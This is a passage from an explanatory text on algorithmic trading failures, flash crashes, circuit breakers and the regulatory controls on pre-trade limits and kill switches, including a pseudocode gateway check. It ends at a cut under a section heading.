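The Shanghai Stock Exchange identified the buyer almost at once, according to its *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16*. At 11:07 it phoned Everbright's managers, who were either out of the office or knew too little to explain. Each order complied with the exchange's rules on price and size. The exchange argued that it can easily spot an order at an absurd price, but that a very large order might be genuine. It also had no automatic check on purchases, because brokers and custodian banks do that job in China. Everbright was trading for its own account, so its own broken quota was probably the last check before its orders reached the market.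 Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013) reports that the firm had to pull power plugs to stop the trading.

Everbright did not tell the public what had happened until 14:19. CNNMoney's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013) reported that before then, the firm sold index futures and exchange-traded funds short and made 87.2 million yuan. The regulator treated this as insider trading, fined the firm 523 million yuan ($85.7 million) and banned four managers from the industry for life, so the penalty was mainly for what Everbright did after the fault. The exchange let all the trades stand, and investors who had bought during the surge kept shares that soon fell back.

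On 20 August, Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to US exchanges in less than an hour. An option is a right to buy or sell a security at a set price. Goldman had just introduced software that matched customers' orders with the firm's own indications of interest, which express a willingness to trade (SEC Actions, *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, 2015). A configuration error turned conditional orders into live ones and priced them all at $1 (SEC, 2015). About 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the market opening.

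Goldman's price checks were much looser before the open than during the day, and the daytime settings would have stopped thousands of the orders. Goldman also had circuit breakers that automatically cut off outgoing orders when too many went out at once, but an employee lifted several of them that day. The SEC found that staff responsible for the circuit breakers did not fully understand the firm's policies on them. Even a block that a trader cannot override can fail if the rules about who else can lift it are weak.

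US options exchanges cancelled or repriced many of Goldman's trades under their rules for trades at clearly wrong prices. The firm lost $38 million, but could have lost $500 million without those corrections, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). That would have been more than Knight lost. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. Part of the penalty was for a separate weakness in its limit on total capital use, which the firm calculated only every 30 minutes and could not enforce automatically.

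### Unauthorised model settings at Two Sigma

Wrong orders can also look normal. At the hedge fund Two Sigma, an employee changed, without permission, the numerical parameters that determine how investment models turn data into trades. Such a change can leave every order at a sensible size and price, in which case pre-trade controls won't block any of them.

In January 2025 the SEC alleged that Two Sigma had waited four years to fix weaknesses that its staff had noticed in its models. The firm paid $90 million in penalties, which also covered a breach of a whistleblower protection rule, and repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025) reports that the firm neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Prosecutors later charged an employee with fraud and money laundering. The law firm Foley & Lardner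 writes that when Two Sigma discovered the employee's changes to the models, the employee made more changes to hide them.

The access matters more here than the motive. If one person can alter a live model without a second person's approval, someone could also do so by mistake, as could a coding agent with the same permissions. The $165 million repayment was more than three times Citigroup's loss, even though each order may have looked normal.

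### The NYSE's skipped auctions, January 2023

Exchanges make similar mistakes. On 24 January 2023 the NYSE failed to hold opening auctions for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities. An opening auction matches waiting orders at a single price, which the rest of the market then uses as a reference. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (March 2026) traces the failure to maintenance work the night before.

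Staff had switched on the exchange's backup trading system for the work. When they tried to shut it down afterwards, they ran the shutdown commands on the main system, which was already off. An automatic check on the backup then failed, partly because the backup was still running. Staff assumed the check had failed only because maintenance was unfinished, and manually marked it as resolved.

Early the next morning both systems were running. The backup sent quotes with a price and quantity of zero for the 2,824 securities to the feed that combines prices from all US exchanges. The main system treated any security with a quote as having already had its auction. This was normally correct, because the NYSE sent no quotes until after the auction.

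At 1:48 staff realised that the backup was on, shut it down and restarted the main system. As at Knight, returning one machine to an earlier state was not enough. The restart cleared the main system's memory, but another program still held the record of the zero quotes and sent it back. By 3:33 staff believed they had solved the problem.

At 9:30 the main system skipped the auctions and went straight to normal trading. Some securities first traded at prices far from those elsewhere, and the market's safeguards paused trading in 84 securities. At 9:48 the exchange told its customers "STATUS: NORMAL". It monitored whether each security was open for trading, but not whether an auction had taken place. Staff discovered the missing auctions at 10:09, while investigating the pauses.

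The exchanges cancelled more than 4,000 trades, and the NYSE paid its members over $5.77 million for their losses. It also paid a $9 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. It now checks that each auction has happened, keeps its own record of auctions instead of inferring them from quotes, and requires a second approval before staff can mark a failed check as resolved.

### The cases compared

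Only some of these errors began in program code. The others began with a typed number, a configuration value, a model setting or a command sent to the wrong machine. AI-written code could therefore add to the coding errors while leaving the others much as they are. A limit on outgoing orders would help against most of these errors, but not against a change like the one at Two Sigma.

The table cannot show how often controls fail, because regulators publish accounts of the errors that got through, while firms usually don't disclose the errors that a hard block stopped.

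| Case | Origin | Control that was absent, weak or bypassed | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Code: old function left on one server | Absent: limit on orders leaving the router | About 45 minutes |
| Everbright, 2013 | Code: defects in an arbitrage system | Weak: spending quota that did not work | About 2 minutes of buying |
| Goldman Sachs, 2013 | Configuration: conditional orders became live at $1 | Weak: price checks before the open. Bypassed: circuit breakers | Under an hour of orders; trades within minutes of the open |
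| Citigroup, May 2021 | Code: removal of one check disabled others | Absent: duplicate-order control, switched off by the bug | 18 minutes after the exchange noticed |
| Citigroup, May 2022 | Typing: value entered as a number of units | Absent: hard block on total value. Weak: alerts and price limit. Bypassed: soft blocks | About 15 minutes |
| NYSE, 2023 | Typing: shutdown command run on the wrong system | Absent: check that auctions had run. Bypassed: failed health check | 39 minutes to find the cause |
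| Two Sigma, SEC case of 2025 | Model setting: unauthorised changes | Weak: protection of live settings | Four years from staff noticing the weakness to a fix |

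## Flash crashes: how automated orders feed on one another

A flash crash is a very fast, large price move that mostly reverses within minutes. It usually takes orders from many firms to produce one. When Citigroup's unintended sales reached European exchanges in May 2022, programs at other firms may have reacted to the falling prices and pushed them lower. A flash crash can also begin without an error. The best-known example, in May 2010, involved a large sell order that ran exactly as its owner had set it up.

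### From one large order to a market without buyers

An order moves the price further when the order book has little depth, meaning few orders are waiting near the current price. Suppose buyers want 10,000 shares of a stock at $40.00 and another 10,000 at each cent below that. A sale of 50,000 shares at once uses up five of these price levels, and the price falls by 5 cents. If market makers have cut their orders to 1,000 shares at each level, the same sale uses up 50 levels and the price falls by 50 cents, or 1.25%.

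Market makers buy in the hope of selling again within seconds, so they lose money if the price keeps falling. Once they have bought as much from a large seller as their own limits allow, they bid lower, bid for less, or stop quoting. Some sell what they have just bought to another market maker, who soon wants to sell it too. This trading adds volume but brings in nobody who wants to keep the shares.

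The lower price then triggers more sales. Many customers leave stop-loss orders, which turn into sales once the price drops to a chosen level. If they have left orders for 20,000 shares at $39.75, the fall to $39.50 triggers them all, and in the thin book they push the price to about $39.30. Banks that have sold clients options that protect against a fall also sell more as the price drops, to hedge. Arbitrage traders spread the move to related markets by buying whatever has fallen most and selling its close substitutes.

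The selling eventually runs out, or buyers return after checking that no news justifies the lower price. A pause in trading can give them time to check. If the security's value has not changed, the price recovers most of the fall.

### 6 May 2010

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, investigated the crash together. MarketWatch published an edited summary of their findings in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

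Worries about Greek government debt had already pushed prices down that day. By 2:30 p.m., the buy orders waiting in the market for E-minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, had fallen from almost $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned.

The group used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of this size, the group had combined manual trading with algorithms that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May they took about 20 minutes.

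Trading volume is a poor guide to how much selling the market can absorb. If two firms trade the same 1,000 contracts between them ten times in a minute, they create a volume of 10,000 though nobody has bought any to keep, and an algorithm set to sell 9% of volume sells 900 more.

Something similar happened in the E-mini. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and hold positions only briefly, bought many of the first contracts, building a position of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them while the algorithm was also selling, and the price fell about 3%. The algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

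In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200 contracts. Standing buy orders fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in those seconds.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. During such a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders but cannot trade (IFM, 2011). The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. In Senate testimony that month, CME's chairman, Duffy (2010), put the rally at more than 40 points, or nearly 4%, within three minutes. CME had an interest in showing that its safeguard worked, but the regulators' staff also concluded that the pause had helped.

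Individual shares then had their own crisis while the futures were recovering. Many market makers had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could investigate. The staff had to decide whether the prices were real, whether they could take the risk, and whether exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave them with only one side of a hedge. Some returned with smaller or less attractive quotes, and a significant number withdrew completely.

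Customers' stop-loss orders kept arriving in a market with few buyers left. Some traded against stub quotes, placeholder prices that market makers post far from the market to meet their duty to quote at all times, so some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges later cancelled them. But over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes were within 10% of their 2:40 prices.

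### The dispute over the cause

The staff concluded that a large automated sale can trigger extreme moves in a stressed market, especially if the algorithm ignores price. Some people thought this put too much weight on one order, and the staff's own figures show why. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 or so by 2:51, while the price was rising fast. CME pointed this out when the findings were released and called the order a legitimate hedge. Up to 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings had sold more than 80,000 contracts net, so the algorithm accounted for less than half of that selling.

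These figures don't rule out the algorithm as a cause. It sold its first contracts while buy orders were disappearing from the order book and the rest after buyers had come back, so the same instructions could do great harm at 2:44 and little at 2:50. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, wrote that there was "no one culprit" and described how arbitrage traders carried the shock from futures to other markets within minutes.

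An early version of *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues in 2011, used the exchange's records of individual E-mini trades to study the high-frequency traders, whom others blamed for the crash. It found that these firms did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. The published version, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that the most active of these firms did not change their trading pattern when prices fell.

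Both findings can be true. A firm that never holds more than a few thousand contracts will resell most of what it buys. This does no harm on a quiet day, but it adds to the selling pressure when one seller has 75,000 contracts to sell. The firms' programs could therefore make the crash worse without having a defect or responding to the crash in a special way.

In 2015 the US authorities offered another partial explanation when they charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' home in west London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders with orders one intends to cancel. They alleged that he used a program to keep large sell orders just far enough above the market price to avoid being filled, and that these orders contributed to the imbalance on 6 May. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

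The plea did not establish how much his orders mattered that day. According to the authorities' timeline, he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall. His orders may have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon, but he had used the same methods on many other days without a crash. Still, the case makes CME's first review look too reassuring. Duffy had told the Senate that the review, covering a period with more than 3 million system messages, found no evidence of improper or illegal activity.

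### Treasury bonds in 2014 and sterling in 2016

Two later events had no obvious culprit. On 15 October 2014, between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on the 10-year US Treasury bond fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. A bond's price rises when its yield falls, so the price jumped and then fell back, the reverse of a flash crash.

*The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint report by staff of the U.S. Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed, the SEC and the CFTC, found no single cause for a 12-minute swing in Treasury prices that day. Weak retail sales figures had moved prices at 8:30 a.m., but they could not explain the larger swing an hour later. The staff searched data on individual participants' trades for a large order or a sudden change in someone's position during the 12 minutes, and found nothing that seemed to have caused the swing.

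The staff found that market depth had fallen sharply in the hour before the swing. Banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a time offered few or no bonds for sale on the main electronic platforms. High-speed trading firms kept their buying and selling prices close together but quoted smaller amounts, which accounted for most of the lost depth. As a group, these firms also started most of the trades that pushed the price up and then down. A flood of cancelled orders slowed processing at the futures exchange, but the staff could not tell whether this contributed to the swing.

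Sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, and soon recovered most of the loss. Bank of England staff estimated that the sales they could see would directly account for a fall of between 1.03% and 2.87%. They based this on how far an imbalance of orders had normally moved the exchange rate in past trading (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, 2018).

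The pound's first drop, of 1.8% in 15 seconds, fits that range and is what a large sell order would produce, but the rest of the fall does not fit. At about 00:07:17 there were almost no orders to buy sterling on the platform studied, which handled 5% to 10% of sterling-dollar trading. Orders returned after about half a minute, nearly vanished again shortly after 00:09, and began to build again from about 00:09:30.

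A committee of central bank officials at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) conducted the official inquiry into the pound's fall. Its *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) found a range of factors rather than a single driver, with the time of day playing a significant part. Traders were selling to hedge options, and stop-loss orders added to the sales as the pound fell. Staff on duty who knew less about which algorithms suited the conditions appear to have made the fall worse. The Independent reported that the inquiry found no "hard evidence" of a typing error but could not rule one out.

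Noss and colleagues also mention a possible side effect of the automatic pause that stopped trading in sterling futures during the fall. Some currency dealers are thought to use futures prices to set their own, so they may have quoted less without them, though the paper cautions that it is hard to know how much this mattered. In 2010 CME had paused the market that was leading the fall, whereas the 2016 pause stopped a smaller market while the main one kept trading.

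### Forced sales in crypto, October 2025

Crypto exchanges have automated one part of the loop. Many of their customers trade perpetual futures, contracts with no end date that let them hold positions much larger than the money they put up. When a customer's losses use up too much of that money, the exchange liquidates the position, or closes it by force. To liquidate a bet on rising prices, the exchange sells.

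On 10 October 2025, a US announcement of tariffs on Chinese imports sent crypto prices down sharply. Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). The liquidations appeared to be a chain reaction, in which each forced sale lowered the price and triggered the next.

One exchange, Hyperliquid, publishes every forced trade, which made it possible to measure the reaction. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, multiplied how far each dollar of forced selling moved the price by how much further forced selling a price move of that size would trigger. The result, the branching ratio, is the amount of new forced selling that each forced dollar sets off:

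```
total forced selling = first forced selling / (1 - branching ratio)
```

At a ratio of 0.9, a first dollar leads to ten dollars in total, and at 1 the cascade no longer dies out by itself. Garcia Seuma found a ratio of only about 0.1 to 0.2, so a first dollar led to a total of $1.11 to $1.25. After the crash began, 88% of the forced selling came within thirty minutes. Garcia Seuma attributes the severity to the size of the first shock, the number of positions in its path, and the loss of liquidity.

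The ratio was low partly because Hyperliquid's backstop, which takes over failing positions outside the order book, absorbed 63% of the forced selling, so those sales did not push the price down directly. Hyperliquid also closed some customers' positions to cover others' losses, a step known as auto-deleveraging. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts that day's auto-deleveraging at about $2.05 billion across 75 coins. A customer who held one of those positions as a hedge would suddenly have lost it.

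The ratio also covers only one exchange. If a sale on Hyperliquid lowered prices on Binance and forced sales there, the calculation would miss those sales. Binance no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, as *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the measurement for the whole market.

### Circuit breakers, price bands and 24 August 2015

A circuit breaker stops trading after a large price move, while a price band blocks trades outside a range around the recent price. After the 2010 crash, US exchanges began pausing a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. They later replaced this rule with a system called limit up-limit down, which combines bands and pauses, as vLex's *Joint Industry Plan* sets out. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five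 minutes. A separate breaker stops the whole US stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%.

The system's hardest early test came on Monday 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy set off heavy selling. E-mini futures reached their 5% limit before the stock market opened, and trading in them stopped from 9:25 to 9:30. In the first minutes after the open, depth was more than 70% below normal in the largest companies' shares and more than 90% below normal in exchange-traded products, according to the SEC staff's note, reprinted in part in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of securities and trade like stocks.

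The market-wide breaker did not trigger, although the largest ETF that tracks the S&P 500 fell by 7.8%. The breaker worked as designed, but it relied on the official index, which fell by only 5.2%. The index used prices from each company's own listing exchange, and by 9:35 the NYSE had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there. For the others, the index still used Friday's closing prices.

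The pauses on individual securities did trigger more than a thousand times. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* gives a total of 1,278, while a Bats executive quoted in Markets Media's *Exchanges Plan Erroneous Revamp* (2016) gave 1,529. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reported an estimate that about 85% of the pauses were in ETFs.

Many trading pauses held prices down. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, highlighted the SEC's finding that 60% of the pauses came while prices were rising from their lows. The reopening rules on NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists many ETFs, made this worse. After a pause, the exchange held an auction but limited how far the price could move from the last trade, to 2% for a security at $25 to $50.

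Suppose an ETF normally worth $48 fell to $40 in the rush and then paused. Even if many people wanted to buy it at $47, the auction could not set a price above $40.80, which is 2% over $40. When trading resumed, the unfilled orders pushed the price straight back up to its band, which could trigger another pause. In the Federal Register's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2015), NYSE Arca conceded that its limits had been "too narrow" and proposed 5% instead of 2% for securities in this price range.

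The exchanges' rules don't fully explain the discounts. Nadig notes that a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100, which contains no NYSE-listed shares, had as big a problem with them as one tracking the S&P 500. The fund industry's trade body, the Investment Company Institute (ICI), thought that the pauses had worked and that the problem was uncoordinated rules for reopening. The ICI was defending its members' products, but the exchanges agreed that reopening needed work. *Joint Industry Plan* (Federal Register, 2017) describes how they later moved reopening to each security's main listing exchange to reduce repeated pauses.

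China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016, and a sell-off triggered them on the first day. A trading pause gives traders time to check what has happened, but it helps much less if they cannot trade at a sensible price afterwards or if closely related markets stay open.

### What a firm's own checks can see

Most of the orders in these events would have passed the checks that might have saved Knight Capital or Citigroup. The mutual fund group meant to sell 75,000 contracts in 2010, and its algorithm split the sale into small orders, so a limit on order size or total position would not have blocked it.

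A price limit in the algorithm would have helped, and the fund group was responsible for requesting one. If someone asked a coding assistant today for a program that sells 9% of recent volume, the assistant could write it without bugs and the program would pass its tests, because the danger would be in the request itself. Replaying a past day's market data would not reveal the danger either, because the recorded orders stay the same however fast the new program sells.

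More caution at each firm does not necessarily make the market safer. When market makers' systems paused in 2010, each firm was sensibly protecting itself, but together the pauses left some shares with no real buyers. Programs that react to the same signal can also all sell at once, as funds with similar positions did in August 2007. *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026) reports that Tobias Adrian, the IMF's outgoing financial markets chief, warned in July 2026 of herd behaviour and flash crashes as market participants adopt AI. The same could happen whether or not a model wrote the code, if many firms' programs stop or sell at the same threshold.

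No firm can see its competitors' limits or stop-loss orders, so it cannot test by itself how its orders and theirs will feed on one another. An exchange can see all the orders on its own market and stop trading there. Regulators can combine records from several markets, but only slowly. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which contains the joint findings on that day's 20-minute crash, came out on 30 September, nearly five months later.

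## Limits and kill switches between the algorithm and the exchange

A trading firm can check its own orders before they reach the exchange and cancel them when something goes wrong. Many firms run these checks at a gateway, the last program an order passes through before it leaves the firm. A gateway that blocks every order above $5 million will stop an oversized order whether it came from a typing mistake, a wrong setting or AI-written code. The firm doesn't need to foresee the fault, as long as the order breaks a limit that the gateway can check.

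### What each control reads and compares

| Control | What it reads | What it compares | What it does on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | The order's price and a recent market price | The gap between them with a set percentage | Blocks or cancels the order |
| Maximum order value | The order's price and quantity | Their product with a limit in money | Blocks the order |
| Maximum order volume | The order's quantity | The quantity with a limit in shares or contracts | Blocks the order |
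| Message limit | New, changed and cancelled orders | Their number per second with a cap | Holds back further messages |
| Throttle on repeated execution | How often a strategy has run | That number with a preset maximum | Disables the strategy until a designated person re-enables it |
| Firm-wide capital limit | Positions and open orders across the firm | The total with a limit based on the firm's capital | Blocks orders that would exceed the limit |
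| Live monitoring | Orders, trades and positions as they happen | Current activity with what staff expect | Alerts staff, who decide what to do |
| Kill switch | A command from staff or from another control | Nothing | Cancels open orders and stops new ones |

The checks on single orders work best against mistakes like Citigroup's in 2022, where one number was far too large. They would have done little at Knight, whose 4 million unwanted trades averaged about 100 shares each. A message limit might not have stopped Knight's orders either. Its router completed about 1,500 trades a second that morning, but these averaged only about ten a second in each of 154 stocks, probably a normal rate for a firm that handled a tenth of US share trading.

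The throttle fits Knight's fault much better. A cap of 1,000 trades per parent order would have been far higher than retail customers needed, but it would still have stopped the router after about a twentieth of the trades it made.

A price collar's effectiveness depends heavily on the price it compares orders with. Suppose it blocks any sale more than 2% below the last trade, and a faulty program's selling pushes the price down by 1.5% at a time. Every order stays inside the collar, and after ten steps the price is 14% lower. If the collar also compared orders with the price from ten minutes earlier, it would block the second step. Knight's 9.5% cap avoided this drift because it used the best price at the moment the router received the parent order. But the SEC pointed out that such a cap does nothing while the market moves by less than 9.5%.

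### Comparing child orders with their parent

The 212 orders that ruined Knight were valid, and the router multiplied them afterwards. The control that fits this fault adds up the child orders and compares the sum with the parent. A gateway that does so, along with the other checks, could work roughly like this:

```
for each child order from the router:
    parent = the order management system's record of the parent order
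    reject if the kill switch is on or parent is missing
    reject if child.side is not parent.side          (buy or sell)
    reject if market_price is missing or out of date
    reject if child.price is outside the collar around market_price
    reject if child.quantity > max_quantity
    reject if child.quantity * market_price > max_value
    reject if messages_this_second >= max_messages

    if parent.filled + parent.open + child.quantity > parent.quantity:
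        reject, disable the router and alert staff
    if firm_exposure + child.quantity * market_price > firm_limit:
        reject and alert staff

    add child.quantity to parent.open
    add child.quantity * market_price to firm_exposure
    send the order

for each report from the exchange:
    trade:   move the traded quantity from parent.open to parent.filled
    cancel:  subtract the cancelled quantity from parent.open
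             and its value from firm_exposure
```

Suppose a router stuck in Knight's endless loop keeps sending 100-share child orders for a 500-share parent order. After five child orders, `parent.open` and `parent.filled` add up to 500, however many of the five have traded. The sixth would bring the sum to 600, so the gateway rejects it and disables the router. This works even if the router's own counter stays at zero, because the gateway keeps a separate count and takes the parent's size from the order management system.

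The gateway's count has to include open orders. If it included only completed trades, and the exchange took 500 microseconds to report each one, a router sending an order every 100 microseconds would send four or five surplus orders before the count caught up. Orders waiting in the book produce no trade reports until someone trades with them, so the router could send any number of those without raising the count. The SEC found that Knight's position limits for its trading groups did not include the firm's exposure from outstanding orders.

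The comparison also limits the damage from other faults, such as the changed configuration line that turned the pension fund's 500-share orders into 50,000-share orders. The first child order passes this check because it equals the whole parent order, and the client pays a worse price for buying everything at once. The gateway rejects the second child order. Only a limit on order size would catch the first, so it is worth having both checks.

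The simplified version leaves out some difficulties. It treats every order as new exposure, while a real gateway would need to recognise orders that reduce a position. If a firm sends one parent's child orders through several gateways, the gateways must share a count, which adds a delay that fast traders are reluctant to accept. A market maker's quotes have no parent order, so the gateway can't make the most useful comparison and has to rely on the price, size and position checks.

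### Knight's losses with a working limit

Knight built up unwanted long and short positions totaling $6.65 billion in about 45 minutes, or roughly $148 million a minute. It lost about $460 million on them, or 6.9 cents per dollar.

The following figures show what a limit might have done if it could block orders, starting with the $2 million that Knight had set for its 33 Account:

| Limit on the gross position | Time until it stops the router | Loss at 6.9 cents per dollar |
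|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $0.14 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million |
| No working limit | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The calculation assumes that the position grew at a steady rate, that losses rose in proportion to the position, that only the faulty orders counted towards the limit, and that the limit took effect immediately.

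The assumption of a steady rate is surely wrong, since Knight's rollback spread the fault to seven more servers partway through, but it hardly affects the estimated loss. With a slower start, the limit would have tripped later, at the same number of dollars. The loss ratio probably overstates the losses under small limits, because Knight could have sold off $100 million of shares with far less effect on prices than $6.65 billion.

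The other two assumptions make the limits look more effective than they would have been. Each second of delay would add about $2.5 million to the position, and Knight's position monitor ran behind when volumes were high. The account also collected leftover trades from several sources, so a $2 million limit might have tripped on an ordinary busy morning, and staff would then have had to work out which program to stop. A limit that low would make no sense for an entire firm as large as Knight, but $100 million might be workable, depending on how much the firm normally held.

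At the same rate, live monitoring without automatic limits would let the position reach $86 million if an alert took five seconds to appear and an operator needed half a minute to read it and press the kill switch. That is far smaller than the position Knight built, but it assumes that the operator believed the alert and did nothing else first.

### What the Market Access Rule and RTS 6 require

The Market Access Rule takes up about two pages of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*. It applies to brokers with access to a securities exchange or a similar venue, including those that lend their access to customers. Their controls must be "reasonably designed" to reject two groups of orders:

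- orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over credit or capital thresholds set in advance
- orders with the wrong price or size, whether singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates

The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, so it cannot rely on a customer's. Its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of trades. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

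The rule sets no numerical limits and does not mention a kill switch, a message limit or a throttle. The SEC has filled some of these gaps through its cases. For example, it said Knight needed to give its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The rule covers securities, so it does not apply to futures such as the E-mini.

European law is more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, applies to firms that trade by algorithm, and the UK kept a version after leaving the EU. Three articles in its chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* cover the controls described here.

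Article 12 requires a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders at any or all venues. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order. Without that information, staff who suspect one algorithm can only cancel every order. The article does not itself require the function to stop new orders. Article 14, on business continuity, covers arrangements for shutting down an algorithm.

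Article 15 requires price collars, maximum order values, maximum order volumes and message limits for every financial instrument. A firm must count each order towards these limits as soon as it sends it. A throttle must disable the system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm must also set market and credit limits based on its capital, among other things, and block orders that could breach its own risk thresholds. It may submit a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the decision and a designated person must authorise it.

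Article 16 requires live monitoring both by the trader in charge of the algorithm and by a risk function that does not report to that trader. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them.

The EU's companion rules for trading venues, reproduced by Better Regulation, require a venue to limit the number of orders each member sends per second, run its own pre-trade controls, and be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders at the member's request. These measures give a firm some help if its own kill switch fails, but a venue sees only the orders that reach it.

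### ESMA's guidance on hard blocks, soft blocks and calibration

RTS 6 lists the limits firms must have but gives little guidance on how tight they should be or who may lift them. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, addressed both questions in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published in February 2026. The briefing draws on a review of pre-trade controls that ESMA and national regulators carried out in 2024, after the May 2022 crash in Nordic shares. Most firms in the review had built such controls into their trading, but their practices differed widely and were not always robust. The briefing is not binding, but national regulators can use it when they inspect firms.

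Under ESMA's definition, a block is hard only if no trader or trading desk can override it, even with a third person's agreement. Changing its parameters requires a thorough review involving risk management and compliance. Traders must not get around the block by splitting an order into smaller pieces.

Soft blocks are optional but strongly recommended. They should use lower thresholds than the hard blocks and warn monitoring staff as well as the trader. Several soft blocks in a row should prompt staff to look for unusual activity. Staff were not prompted to do so when Citigroup's trader dismissed a list of 711 warnings.

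ESMA also recommends requiring active input, such as re-entering the order's parameters, to override a soft block. This is better than an "OK" button, but how much better depends on what the trader has to type. Citigroup's trader might well have typed 58 million into the same wrong box if asked to enter the quantity again. Requiring the trader to type the order's total value as calculated by the system, $444 billion, would be a much better test.

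ESMA's position on child orders is close to the gateway described above. Firms should apply limits to both parent and child orders, and also check the cumulative total, because every child order can be within its limit while the total is not. The cumulative check keeps an algorithm from exceeding its parent order by sending child orders in a loop.

A firm could follow this advice and still repeat Citigroup's error. Citigroup's basket contained 349 stocks, and if a firm treated the order in each stock as a separate parent order, all 349 could pass even though the total was far too large. The briefing does not mention baskets, but RTS 6 calls for limits on the exposure of each trader and desk "where appropriate", and such limits would cover baskets.

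ESMA lets firms set their own numerical limits. It expects them to document their method, support it with data, and account for the type of trading, the instruments and venues, current prices and liquidity, and their appetite for risk. Firms should count how often each control triggers, and test controls before use, after major changes and after any event that suggests a fault. They should also consider the risks of trading signals from AI models. The briefing does not cover AI assistants that write code, but firms have the same duty to have working limits whoever wrote the program.

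### What regulators have found in practice

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and most had adjusted them to the type of algorithm and asset. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that failed them could not leave the firm's gateway.

Most of the weaknesses concerned who was responsible for the controls and who understood them. Some firms had not properly defined or documented that responsibility, and some compliance staff had a poor understanding of how the controls worked. Some firms' lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate each one, which could make those people hard to find quickly.

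The fact that all ten passed is reassuring, but the evidence is limited because the FCA worked from the firms' self-assessments and validation reports, a data request and meetings. Knight's compliance staff had also been satisfied with their firm's controls. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, the regulator used attestations, which are formal statements from a firm, to make sure that two of the firms made progress.

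The Market Access Rule remains in force in the United States, and examiners still find problems with brokers' compliance. The rule has its own section in the *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees US brokers. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* lists unreasonable pre-trade capital and credit thresholds among the findings. ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* advises brokers to fit financial controls to their business and to document any changes they make during the day.

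In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing several of its main rules on how share orders compete across venues, including Rule 611, which protects the best quoted prices. Morrison Foerster's *SEC proposes landmark rollback of core regulation* (2026) describes only conforming amendments to the Market Access Rule. The Market Access Rule refers to Rule 611 in an exemption for brokers that route orders on behalf of exchanges, so its main requirements would probably not change.

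### Loose limits

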